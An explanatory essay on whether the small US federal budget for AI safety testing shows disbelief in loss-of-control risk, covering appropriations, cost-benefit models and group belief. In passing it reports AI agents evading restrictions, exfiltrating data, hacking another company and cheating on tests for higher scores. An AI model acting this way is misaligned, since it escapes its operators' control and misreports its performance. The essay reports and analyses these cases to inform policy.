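# Does low US federal spending on AI safety show that officials do not believe in loss-of-control risk?

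## What the federal government spends on AI safety, and why people read beliefs into it

The United States government has one small center, CAISI in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to test advanced AI systems. Congress gives it about $10 million a year. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to a program that uses AI to speed up science. Some observers compare the two figures and conclude that federal officials do not believe AI systems could escape human control, because people who believed that would spend more. Others attribute the difference to the view that AI companies should pay for safety, to slow congressional budgeting, or to a deliberate choice to regulate lightly.

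### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the policy institute RAND similarly define it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Both definitions require that the system does something its overseers did not want and that the overseers fail to constrain it. A coding agent that deletes files against instructions meets only the first condition if its user switches it off a minute later.

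Federal agencies now have an official term for something close to loss of control. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, which houses CAISI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued voluntary advice to companies that train or test AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions on their own in pursuit of a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed, and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its safeguards for human oversight. NSA's announcement (2026) gives examples of agents that get around restrictions to reach unauthorized systems, move sensitive data elsewhere, or find and exploit security holes. An operator may contain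 such an incident quickly, so not every control incident amounts to loss of control.

The full official phrase is "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which the federal government adopted in 2026 as its term for artificial intelligence, so the agencies are writing about today's AI agents, not a hypothetical successor. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

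OpenAI revealed that a rogue model of its own had hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called this a "loss of control", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Under the stricter definition, that would also depend on whether OpenAI's staff were able to stop the model once they noticed.

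Loss of control differs from misuse in that nobody directed the AI's action. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, or a hacker hijacks someone else's agent, a person intends the harm and uses the AI as a tool. Bias is also different, because although a hiring model that marks down older applicants can do damage for years, its owner can withdraw it at any time. Ordinary malfunction includes cases such as a sales forecast that goes wrong because customers' habits have changed since the training data were collected. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, lists discrimination, this kind of data drift and "unauthorized decisions" as separate types of unintentional failure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes between attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. These distinctions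 matter for the budget because money for "AI safety" or "AI security" can go entirely to preventing misuse and attacks, with none spent on loss of control.

### How Washington decides what to spend

"The budget" for a program can mean any of several numbers. The first is the budget request, the nonbinding amount the president asks Congress to provide. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 through September 2026, NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $831.9 million. Congress provided $1,847.1 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. About $663 million of that went to one-time projects that Congress chose. Even without them, NIST received about $350 million more than the president requested.

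An authorization is a law that sets up a program and may name a sum for it, without providing the money. The sum authorized can be very different from the sum provided. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorized $18.9 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal 2027, but the president later requested $4.0 billion. Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year for it, which the House science committee advanced unanimously in June 2026. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate act.

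That separate act is the appropriation, which provides the money. Congress is supposed to pass twelve of these bills a year, and NIST's funding is in the one for commerce, justice and science. The fiscal 2026 bill came more than three months late. The House approved it on January 8, 2026 by 397 to 28, in a package with two other bills, and the Senate followed a week later by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

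An appropriations act sets totals for large accounts. Instructions about smaller units usually appear in a companion document, either a committee report or, for a final deal between the two chambers, a joint explanatory statement. CAISI's funding appears in a joint explanatory statement, where appropriators set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million of this for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ notes that agencies under the bill must follow the directions in the statement as well as those in the act, so the $10 million limit is binding on NIST.

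When Congress has not finished its spending bills by October 1, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, mostly at last year's level. Fiscal 2027 began this way. Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* that the House cleared a stopgap on September 1, 2026. It lasts until December 11. By the end of November neither chamber had completed the twelve bills, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted a senator on the appropriations committee who expected another stopgap until February or March. These laws can include exceptions, called anomalies, for particular programs, and the White House has asked for some, including extra money for missile defense and fighting wildfires. A program without an exception generally continues at the old rate.

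### The current sums

CAISI's $10 million for fiscal 2026 is the same amount it received in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop. It is about half of one percent of NIST's total for the year, and roughly an eighth of what Britain spends on its counterpart, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget higher, at $15 million, and estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI-readiness tasks the administration has given it. The president has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but Congress has not enacted it.

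The wider figure, at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, includes CAISI's $10 million. (The House Science Committee gives the enacted amount as $56.0 million.) Not all of this money goes to safety. NIST's AI work outside CAISI includes testing deepfake detectors, drafting technical standards, and helping manufacturers adopt AI, according to slides for a March 2026 briefing (NIST, 2026). Some of this work makes AI more dependable, but very little of it bears on whether people could stop a system that had escaped its restrictions.

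The other side of the comparison is the Genesis Mission, a national program to apply AI to scientific research, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments of research awards, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies. The projects include work on pediatric cancer, the electricity grid and the design of nuclear weapon components.

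The $5 billion pledged for Genesis is 500 times CAISI's $10 million budget, but that ratio is somewhat misleading. CAISI's figure covers one office for one year, while the Genesis figure is a sum of pledges that the announcement does not break down by year. The Genesis money is also not all new. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that it would be drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. A more reliable comparison is with the $150 million that Congress gave the Department of Energy in a single 2025 law to clean and organize scientific data for AI systems, which is fifteen times CAISI's annual budget. Either way, there is a large funding gap, with far more federal money going to building and adopting AI than to AI safety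 work.

### What CAISI does with its share

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent director and no power to block a model. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (June 2026) described new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the center test their models before release. The center also chairs a task force that pools expertise on AI and national security from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

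The center's mission is broader than safety and includes some work unrelated to it. NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six tasks. The center is to help write guidelines and voluntary standards, evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security, and compare American and foreign systems. It is also to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' models, coordinate testing with other agencies, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its national security evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", and NIST's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

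The center's output follows the same pattern. It has evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. To measure how easily attackers can hijack an AI agent, it built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of invented files. Its latest draft guidance, which NIST says is open for comment until February 2027, deals with "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help. Uplift is mainly useful for thinking about misuse.

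Two parts of CAISI's work concern loss of control. One is the October guidance on control incidents, which lists ten practices, from monitoring agents for unexpected activity to shutting them down and notifying the government. The other is research on how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores, a small and well-documented case of systems pursuing a goal in ways their operators did not intend. The cybersecurity evaluations are also somewhat relevant, since a model that escaped its operators' control could do more damage if it were good at breaking into computers. But Congress provided a single sum for the whole center, so the $10 million is the most CAISI could spend from that allotment on loss of control, and the true amount must be well below it.

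Such work also happens outside CAISI, so any federal total is uncertain. NSF, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and others fund research on making AI systems reliable, often inside programs with broader aims. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, cited a government dashboard's figure of roughly $3 billion a year for all federal AI research and development. But SCSP (2024) also complained that the government lacks standardized, timely and accurate reporting of such sums. NSF's fiscal 2027 request includes $655.2 million for artificial intelligence, which the House Science Committee reports as one figure, with no separate amount for safety. Visible spending on testing and research that bear on AI safety appears to be tens of millions of dollars a year, and the real total could be higher.

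### Four readings of the gap

People often treat budgets as evidence of attitudes, in praise as well as criticism. When Congress passed the fiscal 2026 funding, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), welcomed it by saying "Budgets are a statement of priorities", and ARI took the new funding as a sign that both parties wanted American leadership in AI. Critics of CAISI's small budget use the same reasoning to infer a lack of concern. The inference is appealing because officials seldom give a probability for loss of control, and they can give a speech about the danger without taking money from other programs, as they must to fund CAISI.

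Officials' spending also doesn't quite match their statements. In July 2026, the same week he announced the $5 billion for Genesis, Kratsios told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte thought the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He had offered an amendment for that amount while the committee was working on his bill, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what the right figure was.

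Four explanations of the gap are in circulation:

- On the doubt reading, spending is low because officials think loss of control is impossible, very unlikely or far off.
- The developer-pays reading has officials taking the risk more or less seriously but expecting AI companies to bear the cost of safety.
- According to the inertia reading, the budget process changes slowly, and would have produced a small number whatever officials believed.
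- The deregulation reading holds that officials want little federal oversight of AI and keep the overseer small on purpose.

These readings can all be true at once. A president may want little regulation while a senator on the appropriations committee repeats last year's figure and a White House adviser thinks OpenAI can pay for its own testing. More than one reading can also apply to the same official, since someone who doubts the risk has less reason to push for a change in the budget.

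## The argument from low spending to disbelief

The doubt reading depends on an argument that its supporters seldom write out in full. It has five premises:

- Officials who believed that AI systems could escape human control would consider the danger grave.
- They would expect federal money to reduce it.
- They would consider the cost theirs to bear, and not the AI companies'.
- They had the power to move money to the problem.
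- They did not move it.

The conclusion is that officials do not believe AI systems could escape human control. This follows only if officials also had no other aim strong enough to keep them from spending. On the deregulation reading, they did have such an aim, since an official might fear loss of control and still keep CAISI small so that no later administration could turn it into a regulator. On the developer-pays reading, officials do not consider the cost theirs, and on the inertia reading, they could not easily have moved the money. So low spending shows that either officials do not believe in the risk or at least one of the argument's assumptions is false.

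Even the premise about how serious the risk is is weaker than it looks. An official can agree with Representative Obernolte that the Hugging Face break-in was a "loss of control" and still regard it as an ordinary security problem. People can also disagree about how harmful much larger failures would be. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economists who model the danger assume a misaligned superintelligence (a system far more capable than people, with aims that conflict with theirs) will harm humans, without considering its incentives to help them.

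The conclusion is also vague, because belief comes in degrees. Two officials might both say they "don't believe" in a catastrophe even if one puts its chance at one in a billion and the other at one in 200. To infer what officials believe from a budget, one has to work out how low a probability the budget implies.

### The "Statement on AI Inconsistency"

Knight Lee attempted this argument on LessWrong, an internet forum where people often discuss AI risk. *A better statement on AI risk* contains a draft "Statement on AI Inconsistency" for experts to sign. The statement compares US spending of $800 billion a year on the military with less than $0.1 billion on AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. It then cites estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity: 2.1% from the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting world events), 5% to 12% from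 AI experts, and 5% from the public. According to the statement, anyone who defends the spending ratio must be 99.999% sure that no such catastrophe will happen.

A second version, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, explains where the 99.999% comes from. Lee assumes that the military danger to a country like the United States is no worse than an 8% chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2100. One 8,000th of 8% is 0.001%. Lee adds that a consistent person's probability today is the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning more. Someone at 0.001% can therefore see at most a 0.05% chance that further study would raise their estimate to 2%, because 0.05% of 2% is 0.001%. To defend the ratio, officials must be almost certain that the experts are wrong and that they themselves will never come to agree with them.

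That step is sound, but the inputs are rough. Lee gives no source for the 8%. The $0.1 billion is an upper limit on federal spending, not a count of it. Lee's notes cite $10 million for CAISI and between $0.1 billion and $0.2 billion for AI safety worldwide. The expert estimates are also rough. In one survey that Lee cites, AI researchers' median estimate was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and a 10% chance that it does so because humans cannot control it, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely.

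In the statement, Lee attributes the low spending to "habit, habit, and habit" and does not conclude that officials disbelieve in the risk. Lee argues that budgets have stayed the same while worries about invasion have declined and worries about AI have grown. In the later letter, Lee grants that politicians probably put the risk low, perhaps at 1%, but argues that the budget is far too small even for a 1% risk. One person can therefore infer from these numbers that officials don't believe in the danger, while another can infer that they don't budget according to their beliefs.

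Several people who replied to Lee questioned whether money would help. One asked whether spending was low because nobody knew how to spend more. The same person asked what the first $0.1 billion a year had achieved, given that people get around every chatbot's safeguards immediately. Another answered that better tests and better tools for examining the inside of models could easily use a billion dollars. A reader of the second version pointed out that a defense ministry knows what to buy, and that nobody had a comparable list for AI safety: "Concrete plans translate into a budget." Someone else suspected that more spending would mostly speed up AI.

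Lee replied that a country whose enemies had built drone swarms that defeated every known defense would not cut its military budget a hundredfold just because its experts were baffled. If there is an even chance that money works about as well against AI risk as against other risks, each dollar is worth half as much as usual, not one 8,000th as much. This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty alone justifies a tiny budget, since only near-certainty that money is useless could justify one. But somebody still has to turn the money into work, and Lee admitted to having only vague ideas about how. Obernolte's withdrawn amendment for CAISI faced the same problem.

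Other readers objected to the comparison itself. One called the opening step a non sequitur, because the right ratio of spending on two dangers need not match their relative size. A footnote to Lee's letter addresses this by assuming that 10% more spending would reduce both risks by a similar proportion. Another reader noted that a democracy can spend this way without anyone holding the implied belief, simply because legislators find it far easier to agree on military spending, which rewards their constituents.

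### What another dollar buys

Comparing AI with the military is unnecessary, because cost-benefit analysis has a direct test for whether to spend more. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, and its probability p falls as spending x rises. The total expected cost is x + pL, the money spent plus the loss weighted by its probability. Another dollar lowers that total as long as

(fall in probability per dollar) × (loss in dollars) > 1.

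The case for spending money on a danger depends on how much each dollar changes its probability, and the size of the probability matters only through that effect. It makes no sense to spend money on a danger with a 10% chance of happening if money can't change that chance, but a cheap remedy for a one-in-a-million danger is worth buying.

When federal agencies assess safety rules, they put a dollar figure on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. At that rate, 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, for a total of $14.2 million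 to prevent one expected death.

In the worst case, loss of control kills everyone in the United States. With 340 million people, each life valued at a round $10 million, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to the $100 million Obernolte thought it might eventually need would cost an extra $90 million a year. A year of that increase pays for itself if it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by about 2.6 in 100 million. At the official value of $14.2 million per life, the loss is $4.83 quadrillion and the required cut falls to 1.9 in 100 million.

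These numbers look strange because the loss is more than 150 times what the American economy produces in a year. They are easier to judge per person. The increase would cost each American about 26 cents, and by the official figure, a typical person would pay that much to lower their own risk of death by 1.9 in 100 million. Counting deaths abroad and future generations, which the calculation leaves out, would strengthen the case for spending. The case would be weaker for a smaller disaster. If loss of control would kill 1% of Americans, the required cut in its probability is a hundred times larger, about 1.9 in a million.

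How strongly an official must believe in the danger to justify the spending depends on what share of the danger the money would remove. The table uses the official value of life and assumes the worst case.

| Share of the risk that $90 million removes | Probability of catastrophe at which the money breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| One hundredth | 1 in 540,000 |
| One thousandth | 1 in 54,000 |
| One ten-thousandth | 1 in 5,400 |
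| One hundred-thousandth | 1 in 540 |
| One millionth | 1 in 54 |

An official who thought the increase would remove a thousandth of the danger should support it even if they put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 54,000, more than a thousand times lower than the superforecasters' median of 2.1%. Congress has not provided the money. Either officials think a catastrophe is almost impossible, or they think federal money can do almost nothing about it, or they don't budget by this kind of calculation. The size of the budget is compatible with all three explanations.

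Richard Posner, a federal judge, did this kind of calculation in reverse in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He divided annual spending on a danger by the loss it would cause to get the annual probability that the spending implied. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports his example that spending $2 billion a year on research against a bioterrorist attack that would cost $1 quadrillion implies a probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true probability was much higher and concluded that the government was spending too little. For CAISI, dividing $10 million by $4.83 quadrillion gives about 1 in 480 million a year.

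It would be a mistake to take that number as a measurement of what officials believe. At the best possible budget the last dollar just breaks even, and it follows that

spending ÷ loss = elasticity × probability,

where the elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Posner's ratio equals the probability only if the elasticity is exactly one. An official who puts the annual risk at 1 in 480 million and has full confidence in the money would choose $10 million. So would an official who puts the risk at 1% a year and thinks that 1% more spending would lower it by a five-millionth of one percent. The budget reveals at most the product of the two numbers.

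Ronald Bailey raised a different objection in Reason, that Posner had counted only direct spending on biodefense and left out intelligence work, military action against terrorists and medical research that would also help. Bailey guessed that including these would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, at least fifty times Posner's figure. CAISI's budget is a similarly incomplete measure, since other agencies and AI companies also pay for relevant research.

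### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out a fuller version of the calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In his model a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the danger. After a period of several years AI either kills everyone or does not, and the risk never returns. Spending x lowers the probability of extinction according to

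δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes that share. (Jones sets the population to one, so it drops out of the formula.) His baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, and a ten-year period. He chooses α so that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 times annual consumption per person, and gives no weight to future generations.

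If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. Elasticity and probability again appear only as a product. Jones suggests cautious values of 0.01 for the elasticity, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, which give 1.8% of income.

Jones gets a much higher answer when he solves the full model, 15.8% of GDP each year in the baseline. This falls to 8.3% if the assumed risk is halved, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population the size of today's. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from ranges such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. The best choice was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the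 runs and zero in 33.1%, typically because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told Gilson (2026), who put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

However, the paper's own figures don't support its baseline answer. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. That spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it counted all ten years of lost consumption, the best choice in the baseline would be to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would produce only about 40 cents of benefit. Spending nothing would also be the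 best choice in more of the simulations.

So Jones's headline numbers overstate how well his model supports the idea that anyone who accepts a 1% risk must favor enormous spending. The model is more useful for showing how much the value of spending depends on tractability, meaning how much an extra dollar would reduce the risk. On his baseline assumptions, $90 million would remove about a millionth of the risk (the bottom row of the table above) and would break even at a probability of 1 in 54, or 1.9%. An official who shared Jones's 1% estimate and his assumption about effectiveness could turn down the increase for CAISI without inconsistency.

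Jones's formula probably understates the benefit of small sums, because in it the first $100 million does hardly any more good than $100 million spent after the first trillion. A testing center with a $10 million budget presumably has some unusually valuable work it can't yet afford.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even with each life valued at $7 million and the benefits discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the package's benefits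 are worth $646 billion.

At the package's average rate, $90 million would reduce the risk by about 22 in 100 million, which is about twenty times the reduction in Jones's baseline and well above the break-even point. But the package's 0.1-point reduction is a judgment, which Shulman and Thornley call a low bar, and it covers three dangers together, so the return on AI spending alone could be better or worse. They disagree with Jones's baseline mostly about how much spending can reduce the risk. Jones, Shulman and Thornley all think the danger is serious enough to justify much more spending than governments now provide.

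*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even if it were only 1%, and calls the present underinvestment "colossal". The estimate is large because it assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain. It therefore measures what safety is worth. Before officials could set a budget, they would also need to know how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

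Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when a society faces several possible catastrophes at once, even if averting each would be worth the cost by itself. A country that has already given up a tenth of its income to prevent one disaster will find it more painful to give up another tenth, but this effect hardly matters for a sum as small as $90 million.

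### Why choices alone do not reveal beliefs

Inferring officials' beliefs from their budgets is difficult because of a general limit on revealed preference, the method of inferring what an agent wants or believes from what it chooses. Economists mostly use the method to infer wants, and take beliefs as given. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts a standard example of how this goes wrong. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi. An observer might conclude that Sam loves wasabi, but Sam thought it was avocado cream. The observer needs to know what Sam believed to infer correctly what Sam wanted.

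The argument from the budget runs in the opposite direction. It assumes that officials want Americans to survive and will pay the usual price for it, then infers what officials believe from what they spend. It has the same weakness, since an error about what officials want leads to an error about what they believe.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses a small calculation to show that people with different wants and expectations can make the same choice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, combining two sets of wants with three sets of expectations about how likely the other player is to accept an offer of a given size.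 Three types care only about their own winnings, and three care equally about both players'. An even split is the best offer for four of the six types, including two of the selfish ones. Those two offer half because they expect the other player to reject a smaller offer.

Two members of Congress could both vote to give CAISI $10 million while disagreeing about the risk of catastrophe. One might put the chance at one in a billion and see no reason to spend more. The other might put it at 2% but expect a larger CAISI to slow American companies and hand the lead to China, an outcome that member fears more.

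Manski also found that a wrong assumption about people's beliefs can make them look indifferent to something they care about. Economists who study why young people go to college have to make assumptions about how those people estimate the financial return. If students ignore their own ability in their estimates, but a researcher assumes they consider it, the researcher may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the return. An analyst who assumes that officials have confidence in federal testing could similarly misread low spending as a sign that they see no danger.

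Observing more choices would help if they were made in different circumstances. Paul Samuelson, who founded the method in 1938, imagined observing one person's repeated choices as prices and income changed, although Manski notes that researchers rarely have such data. CAISI's record is especially limited because three years of identical funding add little to what one year would show, and many people with different aims took part in each decision.

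Advocacy groups have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same spending record. In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* argued that if Congress and the executive branch truly cared about international leadership, they should fund the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, accordingly. The 2026 funding had the same $10 million ceiling for CAISI, but Americans for Responsible Innovation took it as a sign that they did care. Manski's remedy for such ambiguity is to ask people directly for their probabilities and study the answers together with their choices.

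## Whose belief a federal budget could express

Manski's remedy works for one person at a time, so anyone applying it to the federal government would first have to decide whom to ask. The executive branch employs about two million civilians and Congress has 535 voting members, and almost none of them has made a decision about CAISI.

### Three meanings of "the government believes"

In *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) compares two sentences about Russia. "In 1916, Russia believed Rasputin was evil" naturally means that most Russians thought so. Someone who says that Russia expected milder German demands at the Brest-Litovsk peace talks of 1917 means that a handful of diplomats did. Pettigrew points out that the listener has to know some history to tell which people the speaker means.

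"Washington doesn't believe in loss of control" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean any of these:

- Most federal officials think the danger is negligible.
- The officials who decide on the money think so.
- The government acts on that view as its position, whatever its members think individually.

Any of these can be true without the others. Most officials may never have thought about the subject, while the few people who set CAISI's budget worry about it a great deal. Those few could worry about it and still leave in place a budget that makes sense only if the danger is tiny.

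In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List distinguishes aggregate attitudes from corporate ones. An aggregate attitude is a summary of individual views, so claims about what most officials believe, or what the people who decide the budget believe, are claims about aggregate attitudes. A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent in its own right, so it need not match what most members think.

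Even an aggregate attitude depends on how individual attitudes are combined. Suppose three members of Congress put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, 0.1% and 2%. Their median estimate is 0.1%, but their average is 0.7%, seven times as high. Pettigrew adds that it matters whether the people who don't share a belief reject it or have no opinion. Many officials probably have no opinion on loss of control, so it would be misleading to count them as doubters in a survey.

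List also describes common attitudes, which everyone in a group holds and knows that everyone else holds. These matter for budgets because a legislator who worries about AI but thinks colleagues don't has little reason to work on an amendment. People can be badly wrong about each other's views. List cites a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. If members of Congress similarly underestimate each other's concern, CAISI's budget could stay low for years even if most of them fear loss of control.

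### The people who set CAISI's budget

Work on a federal budget usually starts about eighteen months before the fiscal year begins. Several people and offices then have a say in CAISI's share.

| Decider | Can | Cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI and its parent agency, NIST | Propose a sum, argue for it inside the Commerce Department, and divide up NIST's money within Congress's limits | Openly campaign for more than the president requests |
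| Commerce Department | Raise or cut NIST's proposal and weigh it against needs such as the 2030 census | Send Congress a budget without White House approval |
| White House budget office | Set ceilings for departments, rewrite their proposals, and control how fast they spend what Congress provides | Supply money that Congress has not appropriated |
| President | Settle disputes over the request, and sign or veto a spending bill | Strike a single line from the bill |
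| House and Senate appropriations subcommittees for commerce, justice and science | Write the figure for CAISI, whatever the president requested | Exceed their allotted total or take money from another subcommittee's bill |
| Party leaders in Congress | Decide when a bill gets a vote, combine it with others, or pass a stopgap | Usually, get a spending bill through the Senate without votes from the other party |

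During 2026 it became hard to say who speaks for CAISI. The administration hired a director in April and fired that person within days, according to ABC News. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next one resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The officials would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. Some people expect the closer tie to the White House to bring CAISI more money.

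The two subcommittees have the most direct control, because their chairs and senior minority members negotiate the figure. They can disregard the president, as they did when the Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 rejected large cuts to science agencies (Gerard 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). But they work within a fixed total, which in that draft is $81.06 billion for the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA, NSF and a number of smaller agencies (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*). An extra $90 million for CAISI would be about 0.1% of that, so the subcommittees could provide it. They could take it from NASA's or NSF's part of the Genesis Mission, but the Energy Department's part is in another subcommittee's bill, so neither subcommittee has to choose between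 CAISI and Genesis as a whole.

Other members of Congress mostly vote on the finished bill. CAISI's current $10 million is about one eight-thousandth of the Senate's total, and senators who vote yes may be thinking about the FBI, the space program or a bridge in their home state. Members of the House science committee have looked at CAISI more closely, but they can only authorize money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that their chairman, Brian Babin, favored a larger sum than the one in Obernolte's bill.

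The executive branch regains some control once the bill is law. Because Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, the administration could spend less on the center without violating that instruction. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group, warns in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the administration tries to delay and redirect research money more generally.

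The people who decide a budget can also change while it is being prepared. On the usual calendar, agencies would have started on the fiscal 2026 budget in 2024, under President Biden. President Trump's budget office finished the request in 2025, and Congress settled the figure in January 2026. A claim that the figure reflects officials' beliefs therefore needs to specify which of these officials held them.

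### Why their views may not add up to one

Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in a 1992 article that Congress is a "they" and not an "it". Members vote for the same bill for different reasons, and Shepsle saw no way to combine those reasons into an intention of Congress. Even members' preferences about the outcome may not combine into a single preference of the group.

Suppose three legislators are choosing between closing CAISI, keeping it at $10 million and expanding it to $100 million. One wants to spend as little as possible. Another likes the present budget best but would rather expand the center than close it. The third wants to expand it, and would rather close it than keep it at $10 million, because a tiny center gives the public false comfort. Two of the three prefer closure to $10 million, two prefer $10 million to $100 million, and two prefer $100 million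 to closure. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so the result depends on who sets the order of the votes.

This kind of cycle requires someone like the third legislator, whose first and second choices are at opposite ends of the range. Most people who want $100 million would presumably take $10 million over nothing. When everyone has a favorite sum and likes other sums less the further they are from it, the middle legislator's favorite beats every alternative. So cycles are probably not the main difficulty with a single budget line. Shepsle's point about differing reasons is harder to answer, and lawyers who disagree about much else accept a version of it. In *Inside Congress's Mind*, Manning (2015) finds that legal realists, pragmatists and textualists all start from the idea that a body like Congress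 has no subjective intention on the hard questions that reach the courts.

The discursive dilemma shows how differing reasons within a group can mislead an observer about what its members believe. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified the problem in courts with several judges, and Pettit extended it to groups in general. An example in Pettit (2003), *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, resembles the case of AI safety. Three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a raise to pay for protection against electrocution. Each will agree only if they believe that the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against paying for protection even though two of them accept that the danger is serious.

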